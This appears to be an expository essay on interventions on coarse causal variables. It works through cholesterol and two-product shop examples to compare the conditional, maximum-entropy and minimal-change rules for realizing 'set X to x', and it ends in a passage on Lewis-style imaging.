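# What "set X to x" means when X is a coarse variable: rules for choosing the underlying change

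## Why "set X to x" has no single meaning when X is coarse

A coarse variable, or macro-variable, is a quantity that summarizes a more detailed state of the world. Examples include total cholesterol, which adds together different kinds of cholesterol in the blood, a country's GDP, a person's years of schooling and the average temperature of a room. Asking what would happen if such a quantity were raised or lowered is often an incomplete question, because the same value can arise from many underlying states, and those states can have different effects. Lowering total cholesterol to a given level therefore has no definite effect until we specify how the change comes about. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several rules for specifying this.

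The micro-state is the detailed state underneath a coarse variable. For total cholesterol, it is the level of each kind of cholesterol. The aggregation map is the function that takes each micro-state to the value of the coarse variable, in this case by adding the levels. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) defines such a map by two conditions: it reaches every value the coarse variable can have, and it sends at least two micro-states to the same value. The second condition causes trouble because it means the map loses information. We can always convert a height in feet back to inches, but we cannot work out from a total cholesterol of 200 which two levels were added.

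### Observing a value and setting it

Even when X is not a coarse variable, seeing that X is x is different from making X be x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a woman called Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas don't cause her migraines, but someone who sees her eating one should put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65, because the banana is evidence of the deficiency. If a friend makes her eat one regardless of her potassium level, the banana is no longer evidence of the deficiency, and the chance of a migraine is 0.26, her average over all days.

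The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the friend's kind of change as do(X = x), to distinguish it from the observation X = x. His causal models are lists of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. To work out do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x, leaves the other equations unchanged and solves. If the result differs from what one would predict from observing X = x, X and the outcome are confounded, as bananas and migraines are through the potassium.

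Striking out an equation, as this recipe requires, is a problem when the variable is coarse. The equation for total cholesterol is a sum, true by definition, and Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Aggregation* that no experiment can break such a relation. The total can't change while the parts stay fixed. Setting the total therefore requires setting the parts, but the target value doesn't determine what each part should be. Zhu and colleagues picture the arrow between parts and total as reversing when the total is set. In ordinary trading, the sales of each product produce the total, but when management decrees a total, the staff have to find individual sales that add up to it.

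The standard theory doesn't account for the staff's choice. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) observes that the various accounts of intervention all assume that how a variable is set makes no difference to what follows. Statisticians make the same assumption and call it "treatment variation irrelevance", a term Tsao and colleagues take from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. He had in mind cases such as different ways of performing the same surgery, but the variation may also matter when the same total can be made up in different ways.

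### The cholesterol case

Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example about diet. Researchers notice that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, conclude that cholesterol is the cause, and recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to them, cholesterol comes in two kinds: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The diets differ in how much of each they remove, so experiments with different diets give different results.

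In the numerical version each kind is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose two people start with high levels of both kinds of cholesterol, and each has a risk of 0.3. One goes on a diet that lowers LDL, and the other on a diet that lowers HDL. Both go from high to medium total cholesterol, which is all the researchers measure, so the diets appear to work equally well. But the first person's risk has fallen to 0.1, while the second person's has risen to 0.8.

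Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation of a variable *ambiguous* when specifying the variable's value leaves open the values of the underlying causal variables. This ambiguity is a problem for setting the variable but not for observing it. In their example, 20% of the population have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The overall rate of heart disease is then about 0.48. Of the people whose total cholesterol is medium, eight in eleven have the dangerous combination of low HDL and high LDL, so a doctor who reads "medium" off a chart can estimate the risk at about 0.61 and be right on average. No single risk can be given for do(total = medium), because the risk might be far below or far above the population rate, depending on which combination of HDL and LDL the intervention produces.

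Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer someone who asks for the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. One could report the whole range, 0.1 or 0.8, average over prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or say "can't tell". One could also give a single figure, say 0.1, which they regard as misleading unless it comes with a warning that other figures were possible. A randomized trial gives a single figure without that warning. A trial of one drug changes HDL and LDL in a way particular to that drug, and the experimenters see no sign that another drug with the same effect on the total would have given a different figure. Randomizing protects against confounding but doesn't remove this ambiguity. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that such hidden ambiguity may explain why some experiments fail to repeat and why some experiments and observational studies disagree.

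Whether the ambiguity matters depends on which effect one cares about. In a second version of the example, both medium combinations carry the same probability of heart disease, 0.3. Setting the total to medium still doesn't determine which combination of HDL and LDL results, but its effect on heart disease is now definite. Its effect on another disease in the model, which only HDL influences, is ambiguous because the probability of that disease is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when HDL is low.

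(None of this is current medicine. According to *Metabolic Memory in Cardiovascular Disease*, drugs that raised HDL substantially brought no cardiovascular benefit attributable to the rise. *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* describes a 2012 genetic study by Voight and colleagues in which people whose genes gave them higher HDL had no lower risk of coronary disease. But the logic doesn't need HDL to be protective. If HDL does nothing and LDL does harm, lowering the total through LDL helps and lowering it through HDL achieves nothing, and the manipulation is as ambiguous as before.)

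### What has to be added

The missing ingredient has a simple mathematical form. Write M for the micro-state. In Definition 4 of their paper, Zhu and colleagues let do(X = x) come with a probability distribution q over micro-states, subject to one condition: every micro-state to which q gives any weight must have X = x. The effect on an outcome Y then follows by averaging (for a continuous micro-state, the sum becomes an integral):

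P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₘ q(m) · P(Y = y | do(M = m))

Each term on the right is an ordinary intervention on the detailed state, weighted by q. A micro-state that brings X to x is a *realization* of do(X = x), and q is its *realization distribution*. If q puts all its weight on one micro-state, the instruction is fully specific. In the cholesterol table, if q gives probability p to the combination with high LDL, the risk after setting the total to medium is 0.1 + 0.7p. The risk can therefore be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, because "set the total to medium" doesn't specify p.

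Tsao and colleagues call essentially the same object the "aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution", or ACID. They hold that anyone who makes a causal claim about an aggregate presupposes one, knowingly or not. This strong claim seems right, though the choice of distribution doesn't matter if every part has the same effect per unit, because all distributions then give the same answer. They note that for the effect of years of schooling on later wages, this would mean that an extra year of kindergarten affects wages exactly as much as an extra year of high school.

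They also notice that, besides the values of the parts, the instruction leaves open whether the intervention disconnects the parts from their usual causes or only makes them add up to the target while those causes keep operating. Tsao and colleagues require the disconnection. Without it, a common cause of the parts and the outcome could produce a correlation that is mistaken for an effect of the total. For linear models, they also require that one more unit of X have the same effect whatever level X starts from. The general form includes neither requirement, only that the micro-states have the right total.

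Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, thinks there may be no natural way to realize a change in a coarse variable. Suppose A and B are unconnected switches, and C is 0 when they are in the same position and 1 when they are in different positions. Flipping either switch changes C from 0 to 1. The case is symmetrical, so nothing about C favours either flip, but if A controls a light and B an alarm, the results are very different. He thinks total cholesterol presents the same problem.

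A *default realization rule* is a general way of choosing the realization, or the realization distribution, when the instruction doesn't supply it. One such rule, from the study of how causation works at different scales, spreads the probability as evenly as possible over the micro-states that fit the coarse value. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses this maximum-entropy distribution to define interventions on coarse variables. For medium cholesterol, the rule puts half the probability on each combination, which gives a risk of 0.45. The rule has a respected precedent in thermodynamics, but as Zhu and colleagues point out, "evenly" has no fixed meaning for continuous quantities until one chooses a scale for measuring them, and having to choose brings back some of the ambiguity the rule was meant to remove.

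### A shop with two products

Cholesterol with two levels is too crude for comparing rules, and Zhu and colleagues have a better example, a shop that sells two products at different prices. Here is a version with numbers. Product 1 sells at 10 and product 2 at 2. The units sold of each, X₁ and X₂, vary from week to week independently of each other, following normal distributions with variance 1 for product 1 and variance 9 for product 2. Sales of the expensive product thus typically stray from their average by about one unit, and sales of the cheap one by about three. The coarse variable X is total units sold and the outcome Y is revenue:

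X = X₁ + X₂

Y = 10X₁ + 2X₂

There is no hidden common cause in this shop, and no uncertainty about the mechanism, since anyone can read the prices off the shelf. Now the manager tells the staff to sell ten more units than last week. If they sell ten more of product 1, revenue goes up by 100. If they sell ten more of product 2, it goes up by 20. They could also do some of each, or promote one product at the expense of the other:

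| Change in product 1 | Change in product 2 | Change in total units | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +100 |
| +5 | +5 | +10 | +60 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| −5 | +15 | +10 | −20 |

In general, if a of the ten extra units are of product 1, revenue changes by 10a + 2(10 − a) = 20 + 8a. Setting the total does not determine a, so it does not determine the change in revenue. The effect per unit of X is 2 + 8d, where d is the share of the extra units that are of product 1. A default realization rule for this shop has to specify d or a distribution over it, or give a reason for specifying neither.

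In the last row of the table, total sales went up but revenue went down, even though every unit of either product brings in money. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano and colleagues, 2025) calls a comparison incongruent when the total rises while at least one of its parts falls, and shows that such comparisons can enter the estimated average effect of an aggregate with negative weight. In principle, a study could therefore report that a treatment is harmful even though each of its components is beneficial.

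The ambiguity clearly arises in the shop, which is a linear model with normally distributed variables. Spirtes remarks in passing that it doesn't seem to arise in such models, but that is hard to accept unless one has already assumed some way of dividing up the extra units.

There are four main positions on what the manager's instruction means. The conditional rule, which Zhu and colleagues find natural when nothing further is known about the system, is to draw the micro-state from its distribution in the observed population when X = x. The minimal-change rule is to move to the micro-state with X = x that is nearest to the present one, by a stated measure of distance. It is related to David Lewis's and Robert Stalnaker's idea that "if" sentences are about the closest possible world. Under the agreement rule, do(X = x) has a definite effect only if all its realizations have that effect, which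 is close to how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* interprets claims about what would follow an intervention. The fourth position is to adopt no default and have the staff ask the manager which product she meant.

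## Drawing the micro-state from the observed distribution

Suppose the staff can't reach the manager to ask which product she meant, but they do have years of sales records. They could look up the weeks in which the shop sold the total she wants, pick one of those weeks at random and reproduce its mix of products. This is the conditional rule. Zhu and colleagues call it the "natural micro-realization", and it amounts to one particular choice of the realization distribution q:

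q(m) = P(M = m | X = x)

In the cholesterol example, a treatment that followed this rule would leave eight in eleven patients with low HDL and high LDL. Their risk of heart disease after setting the total to medium would be 0.61, the same figure the doctor reads off the chart. People with a high total have a risk of 0.3, so lowering the total from high to medium by this rule roughly doubles the risk. No doctor would design such a treatment. The rule gives only the effect of a change that reproduces the mix of people already found at the medium level.

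### Reading the effect off the records

The main argument for the rule is a theorem. Suppose nothing confounds the micro-state and the outcome, so that setting M to m has the same consequences for Y as observing M = m. Theorem 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues states that under the conditional rule the same then holds for the coarse variable:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = P(Y = y | X = x)

The proof takes three lines:

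P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₘ P(M = m | X = x) · P(Y = y | do(M = m))

= Σₘ P(M = m | X = x) · P(Y = y | M = m)

= P(Y = y | X = x)

The first line puts the rule's q into the general formula for setting a coarse variable. The second uses the absence of confounding. The third uses the law of total probability and the fact that the micro-state fixes X, so once we know that M = m, X = x gives no further information about Y.

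This result follows largely from the definition, which picks a q that makes the sum equal the observed probability. It is still useful because it lets people predict the effect without a model of the micro-level. They need to know that nothing confounds M and Y, but not what any particular micro-state does to Y. Zhu and colleagues imagine a retailer with thousands of kinds of shampoo whose managers see only total bottles sold and total revenue. Those two series are enough to predict what a new sales target will do to revenue, provided that the staff meet the target by drawing the individual shampoo sales from their joint distribution at that total. If the staff used some other rule, the managers would usually need to know the prices.

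In the two-product shop, where the sales of the two products are independent with variances 1 and 9, the prediction is easy to work out. When total sales run ten units above average, on average one of the extra units is of product 1 and nine are of product 2. Revenue is higher by 10 + 18 = 28. Per unit of X this is

Cov(Y, X) / Var(X) = (10·1 + 2·9) / (1 + 9) = 2.8

which is the slope one gets from regressing weekly revenue on weekly total sales. Someone who had no idea what either product costs could find it.

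The split between the products depends on how much their sales vary, not on how much of each the shop sells. Product 1 could be the bestseller and still supply only a tenth of the extra units, because its sales hardly move from week to week. This may not be what people mean by selling more in the usual way. Zhu and colleagues describe a company that enters a second country where customers buy in the same proportions as at home. Sales of every product rise by the same percentage, so the average price per item stays the same. If our shop normally sells 50 units of each product, its average price is 6, and selling ten more units in those proportions brings in 60, more than twice the 28 under the conditional rule. Proportional growth seems at least as natural a reading of "more sales". Zhu and colleagues accept that the reading that removes confounding may not be the easiest to interpret.

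The rule is also awkward to carry out because it requires random draws. The shampoo company would have to sample thousands of sales figures and then find a way to bring each of them about, which could be expensive. A simpler version gives the average effect without random draws. If the products are independent, the company divides the increase in total sales among them in proportion to their variances. To raise the total by ten units, it sells one more unit of product 1 and nine more of product 2 than it otherwise would have. The slope is again 2.8.

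### Two owners with the same records

Zhu and colleagues compare two identical shops whose owners want to know how revenue depends on total sales. Owner A follows the conditional rule, finds that each extra unit brings in 2.8, and sees that her experiment agrees with her records. She concludes that nothing confounds total sales and revenue.

Owner B has another method. She watches how many units of product 1 customers buy, and then turns the advertising for product 2 up or down until the total hits her target. Every extra unit she produces is a unit of product 2, so her experiment gives a slope of 2. Her records, which are the same as Owner A's, give 2.8. She concludes that something confounds total sales and revenue, and she can even say what it is. Revenue satisfies

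Y = 2X + 8X₁

so from her point of view X₁ is a disturbance that affects revenue on top of the total. In the records this disturbance is correlated with the total, because weeks with strong sales of product 1 tend to be weeks with high total sales. The correlation adds 8·1/10 = 0.8 to the regression slope, which is exactly the gap between 2.8 and 2.

Owner A can write the same revenue as

Y = 2.8X + 8(X₁ − 0.1X)

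Here the term in brackets is uncorrelated with X, so she sees no confounding. Both equations hold in every week, and the owners agree on every fact in the records. They differ over what stays fixed when the total changes. Owner B holds product 1's sales fixed, while Owner A holds fixed the difference between those sales and the amount expected from the total. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a choice of coordinates. The total is one coordinate of the micro-state, and do(X = x) has no meaning until someone picks the others. They prove that if the prices differ, a suitable choice can produce any slope. An owner who held product 2's sales fixed would find a slope of 10.

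Owner B's data can be called confounded even though this shop has no hidden common cause, which is what people usually take confounding to mean. The gap causes the same kind of error as a hidden cause would. If she plans next month's budget from the regression line, she will overestimate the revenue from each extra unit of advertising by 0.8.

A third owner stops selling product 2 and meets the target with product 1 alone. Revenue is then exactly ten times the total, but in the records it varies a good deal among weeks with the same total. Zhu and colleagues show that no single causal equation from total to revenue, even one with a confounded noise term, can fit both the records and this experiment, so a badly matched realization can cause problems beyond a wrong slope.

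### When the shop also knows why sales are high

The phrase "the distribution observed when X = x" is ambiguous if X has recorded causes. Suppose that in half of all weeks the shop runs a campaign that adds five units to the expected sales of product 1 and has no other effect. Without the campaign, the shop expects to sell 10 units of product 1 and 30 of product 2. The manager orders a total of 45 in a week with no campaign.

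If the staff condition on the total alone, they draw from all past weeks with 45 sales. About 78% of those are campaign weeks, in which product 1 makes up a lot of the sales, and the expected revenue is about 202. If they also condition on there being no campaign, the weeks they draw from contain 10.5 units of product 1 on average, which gives an expected revenue of 174. Both calculations follow the conditional rule, but their results differ by 28, as much revenue as ten extra sales would add.

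Lemma 10 of Zhu and colleagues gives the condition under which the choice makes no difference. Let W be the cause of X, here the campaign, and suppose W affects the outcome Y only through the micro-state M. Drawing M from P(M | X = x) gives the outcome distribution P(Y | X = x), and drawing it from P(M | X = x, W = w) gives P(Y | X = x, W = w). The two agree for all values exactly when W and Y are independent given X. In the shop, this would happen if the campaign added half a unit of product 1 and four and a half of product 2. The two products normally share an increase in that ratio, so once the staff knew the total, knowing about the campaign would not help them predict revenue any better. The condition involves only W, X and Y, so one can check it without product-level data.

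If the condition fails, a diagram that shows only the coarse variables needs an extra arrow directly from the campaign to revenue. The arrow is a side effect of aggregation, since the campaign works entirely through sales. Zhu and colleagues think it is right to condition on the cause as well when the question concerns only cases in which the cause has that value. This seems sensible, since the staff know that no campaign is running, but they also know the season, the weather and last week's sales. Each further fact they condition on brings the draw closer to what this particular week would have looked like but leaves fewer past weeks to draw from, and the conditional rule doesn't specify when to stop adding facts.

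### Events defined by a threshold

The rule has already been used to explain rare events, such as a technical failure or a market crash. People explain these with short chains of events, for example "the load was extreme, so the temperature was extreme, so the machine failed". An event like "the temperature was at least x" is a coarse variable with two values, and Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, had to decide what it means to set such a variable to false. Lowering the temperature to just below x makes the event false, but the machine will probably still fail, whereas lowering it to an ordinary level would have a very different result.

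Haghighat and Janzing draw the temperature from its observed distribution, given that the event is true or false. Since extreme temperatures are rare, setting the event to false nearly always gives an ordinary temperature. Setting it to true gives a typical value from the extreme range, which may differ from that day's actual temperature. They regard this as an advantage because a claim about typical extreme values is more general and easier to refute than a claim about one exact reading.

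For a single unconfounded cause and effect, the theorem guarantees that the two-event model gives the right probabilities. One can then ask how well the first event explains the second. Haghighat and Janzing use the score

1 − log P(effect | do(cause)) / log P(effect)

which is close to 1 when forcing the cause makes a rare effect likely. In their example both variables are normal with a correlation of 0.5. When the cause is at least three standard deviations above average and the effect at most half as far out, the score is roughly 0.8 or higher, and they would accept the statement that one is large because the other is.

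When several events must be set at once, Haghighat and Janzing draw a value for each independently, which loses information. In one of their examples, X strongly lowers Y, and both raise Z. They want to say that Z was large because Y was large while X was normal. "Normal" covers a band of values, and within that band lower values of X tend to accompany large values of Y. Drawing independently removes this tendency, so the model of events no longer matches the detailed model exactly. They accept the loss because they want explanations simple enough to put into words, and they measure its size in each case.

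### Sampling and intervening

Tsao and colleagues raise an objection that at first seems decisive. If do(X = x) only meant conditioning the whole system on X = x, the experimenter would wait until the total happened to equal x and then record the outcome. They write that this "mistakes a sampling technique for an experimental intervention". An association produced by a common cause of the parts and the outcome would then be mistaken for an effect of the total.

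The shop can illustrate this with one addition. Let the number of people who walk past vary from week to week, with variance 1 in suitable units. Each unit of footfall adds two units to the sales of product 2. It also adds 5 to the takings of a vending machine by the door, which the shop counts as revenue. The variances of the two products are still 1 and 9, with footfall responsible for 4 of the 9. The regression slope is now

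(10·1 + 2·9 + 5·2) / 10 = 3.8

and the additional 1.0 comes from the vending machine. If the shop gave both products away free, so that extra units brought in nothing, the records would still show revenue rising by 1.0 for every unit.

Equating setting with observing can also make a powerful cause look negligible. In an example from Haghighat and Janzing, a fair coin influences two events. The first event always happens on tails, and on heads it happens with some small probability, say 1%. The second happens only if the coin shows heads and the first event has happened. Among cases where the first event occurs, the second follows about 1% of the time. Forcing the first event to happen makes the second follow half the time, because the first event then happens every time the coin shows heads.

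But the conditional rule doesn't require anyone to wait for the right total. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the records only supply the micro-states, and each micro-state m is then set by an intervention, do(M = m). The staff use the records to choose a mix of products, then impose it whatever the footfall, so the vending machine takes no more than usual and the effect is still 2.8. Tsao and colleagues themselves describe this version, in which the parts have their observed distribution given the total but no longer depend on their usual causes. In linear models with normal distributions, it meets their conditions for a valid intervention on an aggregate. Their objection therefore rules out conditioning the whole system on X = x, but not the conditional rule.

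The rule does lose its main advantage when footfall affects both sales and revenue, because the premise of the theorem fails and the 2.8 cannot be found from totals and revenue alone. Comparing weeks with the same footfall gives a different number. Among such weeks product 2 has a variance of only 5, so an increase divides between the products in the ratio 1 to 5, and the slope is (10·1 + 2·5) / (1 + 5), or about 3.33. This is also a causal effect. As Zhu and colleagues show for adjustments of this kind, it is the effect of drawing the mix from weeks with the same total and the same footfall. The problem is the same as with the campaign, except that footfall also affects revenue directly.

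| What the staff do | Revenue per extra unit |
|---|---|
| Wait for weeks that happen to have the target total | 3.8 |
| Impose a mix drawn from weeks with that total | 2.8 |
| Impose a mix drawn from weeks with that total and the same footfall | 3.33 |

An analyst who controls for footfall and an owner who imposes mixes regardless of footfall will therefore disagree, though neither has made a mistake.

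An experimenter can even choose a mix that makes the experiment agree with the confounded records. If 2.25 of every ten extra units are of product 1, revenue rises by 3.8 per unit, and with the right amount of random variation in the mix, the whole distribution of revenue matches too. Zhu and colleagues show that such mixes exist when the prices differ enough. If both products cost the same, the mix doesn't affect revenue, so no mix can reproduce the vending machine's records. Agreement between an experiment on totals and the observed relation is therefore weaker evidence against confounding than it would be for an ordinary variable.

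### Totals that never occurred, and other shops

If X has never been x, there is no observed distribution to draw from, so the rule gives no answer. Tsao and colleagues point out that people often want causal estimates precisely because they plan to try something new. This problem is easy to miss with normal distributions, because they give every total some probability, however small. The formula for the shop will return 2.8 per unit for a total of a million, but that answer comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from any week observed at the shop.

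An example that Tsao and colleagues construct for a slightly different purpose shows the limits of the conditional rule. Two parts vary independently and uniformly, the first between −2 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1. One unit of the first part adds 2 to the outcome, and one unit of the second adds 3. The total can't exceed 3, so the rule can't be used to set it to 4. Within the possible range, the effect of raising the total depends on the starting point, even though the effect of each part is constant. Raising the total from −2 to −1 adds 2.5 to the outcome, while raising it from −0.9 to 0.1 adds only 2. When the total is very low, both parts must be low, and on average they share any increase equally. In the middle of the range, the second part averages zero whatever the total, so the whole increase comes from the first part.

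A defender of the rule can reply that it should give no answer for a total nobody has seen, because records that contain no such weeks can't show what such weeks are normally like. This is a good reply to someone who wants to know what the data support, but it is less helpful to staff who have to meet the target by Saturday.

The answer also changes with the population. At a branch in another town, the two products might have the same prices, 10 and 2, but sales variances of 9 and 1. The rule then gives (10·9 + 2·1) / 10 = 9.2 per unit, more than three times the figure for the first shop, although the mechanism that turns sales into revenue is identical. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who adopts the rule has to accept this dependence on context. That is reasonable if whoever reports the 2.8 also reports which shop it came from, but it would be an error for head office to apply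 the figure to every branch.

Interventions made under this rule don't change the distribution of mixes at each total, as long as the staff follow the rule faithfully. Each intervention adds a week to the records on which later draws depend, but whatever total the manager orders, the mix for that week is drawn from the old distribution at that total. Owner B's method does change the distribution. After a year of adjusting only product 2, her high totals are the weeks in which she sold a lot of product 2, and a regression on that year's records gives a slope of 2.

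### Spreading the probability evenly

The maximum-entropy rule also draws the micro-state at random, but it makes all micro-states with X = x equally likely, however often each one occurs. The best case for this rule comes from thermodynamics. Zhu and colleagues note that in a system at equilibrium, the micro-states that fit the measured volume and pressure are equally likely, whether someone has observed those quantities or set them.

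This precedent supports the conditional rule at least as strongly. In a gas at equilibrium, the observed distribution given X = x is already even because of how gases behave, so the two rules agree. Nothing comparable keeps a shop's sales evenly mixed. If we spread the probability evenly over all the ways two non-negative sales figures can add up to the target, each product supplies half of any increase on average, and the slope is 6. If the shop then starts to record the red and blue versions of product 1 as separate products, an even spread over the three products gives each a third of the increase. Product 1 in its two colours now supplies two-thirds, and the slope rises to about 7.33, even though only the stock list has changed. The conditional rule still gives 2.8, because product 1's combined sales vary as they did before.

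Uniform interventions are central to the theory of causal emergence, which Erik Hoel introduced in 2013. According to this theory, a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relations than the detailed description. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* that the theory measures this strength by setting the system's state at random, with every state equally likely, and calculating how much information that state carries about the next one. This quantity is the system's effective information. In their example, seven of the eight micro-states make up one coarse state and the eighth makes up the other. The effective information is 0.55 bits for the micro-states and 1 bit for the coarse states, and they count the difference of 0.45 bits as causal emergence.

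Some or all of such a gain can come from the uniform distribution itself. Suppose seven micro-states jump at random among themselves and the eighth never changes, and the two coarse states are the group of seven and the eighth alone. Setting the eight micro-states with equal probability puts the system in the group of seven 7/8 of the time, while setting the two coarse states with equal probability puts it there only half the time, so the two calculations describe different experiments. If we instead set the coarse states with probabilities 7/8 and 1/8, to match the experiment on the micro-states, the effective information is about 0.54 bits at both levels and the gain disappears. All of the apparent emergence in this system therefore comes from testing the eighth state more often.

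Yang and colleagues credit Eberhardt and Lee with the criticism that maximizing effective information without constraints can lead to ambiguity and to violations of commutativity. Commutativity roughly means that summarizing a state and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then summarizing. Yang and colleagues respond by requiring the coarse model to also predict the detailed data to within a fixed error.

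Their method for learning coarse variables from data combines the two rules. It weights each observed micro-state by the uniform density divided by the observed density of its coarse value. The weights make all coarse values equally common, but micro-states that share a coarse value get equal weights, so their relative proportions stay as observed. The method therefore chooses x uniformly, then chooses the micro-state by the conditional rule. Many discussions of "uniform interventions" would be clearer if they separated these two choices.

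The choice of distribution matters less when the purpose is to test a coarse model. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated systems to compare more than thirty ways of measuring whether a coarse model correctly explains a detailed one. One version of their own measure picks some coarse variables, sets them to values drawn uniformly, samples a micro-state compatible with those values, and compares how the two models then behave. A correct deterministic model has to match the detailed one for every compatible micro-state, so it scores zero under any sampling distribution.

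The distribution does affect how many interventions it takes to expose a wrong model. On most of the systems, about 30 were enough. Méloux and colleagues also built small neural networks that rank the items in a list, and paired them with an explanation that is wrong only when the first item is the smallest. For a list of length n, this happens with probability 1/n, and they calculated that catching the error 95% of the time takes about 2.5n interventions. Their measurements followed the predicted linear trend. Drawing from the observed distribution can therefore slow the search for errors, as it would have here if the smallest item seldom came first in the observed lists.

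Researchers who study neural networks face a similar decision when they overwrite part of a network's internal activity to find out what that part does. They can replace the activity with zeros, with its average, or with activity recorded while the network processed another input. Recorded activity is closest to the conditional rule, since the network has produced it. An average may be a state the network never enters. If two units are always at (1, 0) or (0, 1), for example, their average is (0.5, 0.5), and what the network does there may reveal little about how it normally works. However, the results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that realistic states aren't enough for a good test. In six small systems with planted errors, a measure that copies activity from one run into another detected two of the six. Their own measure, which also injects random noise into the parts that the explanation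 treats as irrelevant, detected all six. The difference may not be due only to how activity was replaced, because the copying measure also checks only the final output. In a test that involved states the system can't normally reach, the noise sometimes pushed a correctly explained system into those states too, which raised the error of the correct explanation and made it harder to tell apart from the wrong one.

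## Making the smallest micro-change

The conditional rule does not depend on a system's current state. If a doctor wants to bring two people's total cholesterol to medium, one from high and the other from low, the rule gives both a combination drawn from the same pool of people already at medium. But when the shop's manager asks for ten more units than last week, her staff might reasonably start from last week's sales and make the smallest change that adds ten units. This minimal-change rule is appealing because the intervention changes what the manager asked for and as little else as possible.

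### The closest world

The rule comes from philosophical work on sentences such as "if it had rained, they would have cancelled the match". Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) analysed these sentences using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. In the standard summary, given by Halpern (2018) in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true in our world when B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true. In the example, we imagine a day as much like the actual one as the rain allows, and ask whether the match is cancelled. Stalnaker assumed there is always exactly one closest world, while Lewis allowed ties and required B to hold in all the tied worlds.

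Causal models have their own version of minimal change. In *Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model*, Kuroki (2017) reads "had X been x" as an instruction to modify the current model as little as possible, by replacing only the equation for X. That doesn't help the shop's staff, because total sales are a sum by definition and they can't work out from the price equations which product to sell more of. They need a measure of closeness between micro-states.

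An instruction to set a coarse variable contains an implicit "or". "Set total cholesterol to medium" means "produce high HDL and low LDL, or low HDL and high LDL". Closest-world accounts can handle the "or" because they can consider the closest worlds where a sentence is true, whatever the sentence's form. Standard causal models can't handle it, and Halpern argues that this difference is more than a matter of vocabulary. He proves that causal models without feedback correspond exactly to a certain class of closest-world structures, as long as no supposition contains an "or". The correspondence fails if we also allow models with feedback whose equations still have a single solution. The formula he uses to show this has no "or" in its supposition, but proving the formula in the closest-world theory requires an axiom that has an "or" in its supposition.

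### Moving probability to the nearest possibility

When we are unsure which world is actual, we need a version of the idea that works with probabilities, such as the one Lewis introduced in 1976, called imaging. The cholesterol population from earlier shows how imaging differs from ordinary conditioning. In that population, 48% of people have low HDL and low LDL, 8% have high HDL and high LDL, 12% have high HDL and low LDL, and 32% have low HDL and high LDL. The last two groups have medium total cholesterol.

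To condition on a medium total, we throw out the other 56% and scale up the remaining groups, keeping their ratio of 3 to 8. This is the same as dividing the 56% between the two medium groups in that ratio. Imaging instead moves each excluded group to the medium combination closest to it. If we count a change in HDL as larger than a change in LDL, people with low levels of both move to low HDL and high LDL, and people with high levels of both move to high HDL and low LDL. Afterwards 80% have low HDL and high LDL, and 20% have the reverse. The share with high HDL is still 20% because nobody's HDL has changed.

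If we count a change in LDL as larger, everybody keeps their LDL instead. If we count the two changes as equal, each excluded group is one step away from both medium combinations, and we need a way to break the tie.

| Which change counts as larger | Share ending with low HDL and high LDL | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 80% | 0.66 |
| LDL | 40% | 0.38 |
| Neither, ties split evenly | 60% | 0.52 |
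| Neither, ties split by prior probability | 73% | 0.61 |

The last row is the conditional rule's answer. *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) reports that Lewis described imaging as a minimal revision of the probabilities that makes the supposition certain. But a revision is minimal only relative to a measure of closeness, and here the risk ranges from below the population rate of 0.48 to well above it, depending on the measure.

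The averages also don't show how the effect differs between individuals. If HDL stays fixed, moving to a medium total lowers the risk from 0.3 to 0.1 for someone who starts with high levels of both, but raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 for someone who starts with low levels of both. The minimal-change rule can assign these two people different risks, whereas the conditional rule assigns each of them 0.61.

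### Why do(X = x) is already a kind of imaging

For ordinary variables, imaging and Pearl's do-operation agree under two provisions. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, requires first that worlds with the same past count as equally close, where the past means everything the action can't affect. The second provision is that equally close worlds share the incoming probability in proportion to what they already have. The philosopher James Joyce calls this way of splitting ties "Bayesianized imaging". If S(w′) is the set of worlds with X = x that are closest to w′, the new probability of a world w is

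P_new(w) = Σ P(w′) · P(w | S(w′))

with the sum running over all worlds w′. A world that already has X = x is closest to itself and keeps its own probability.

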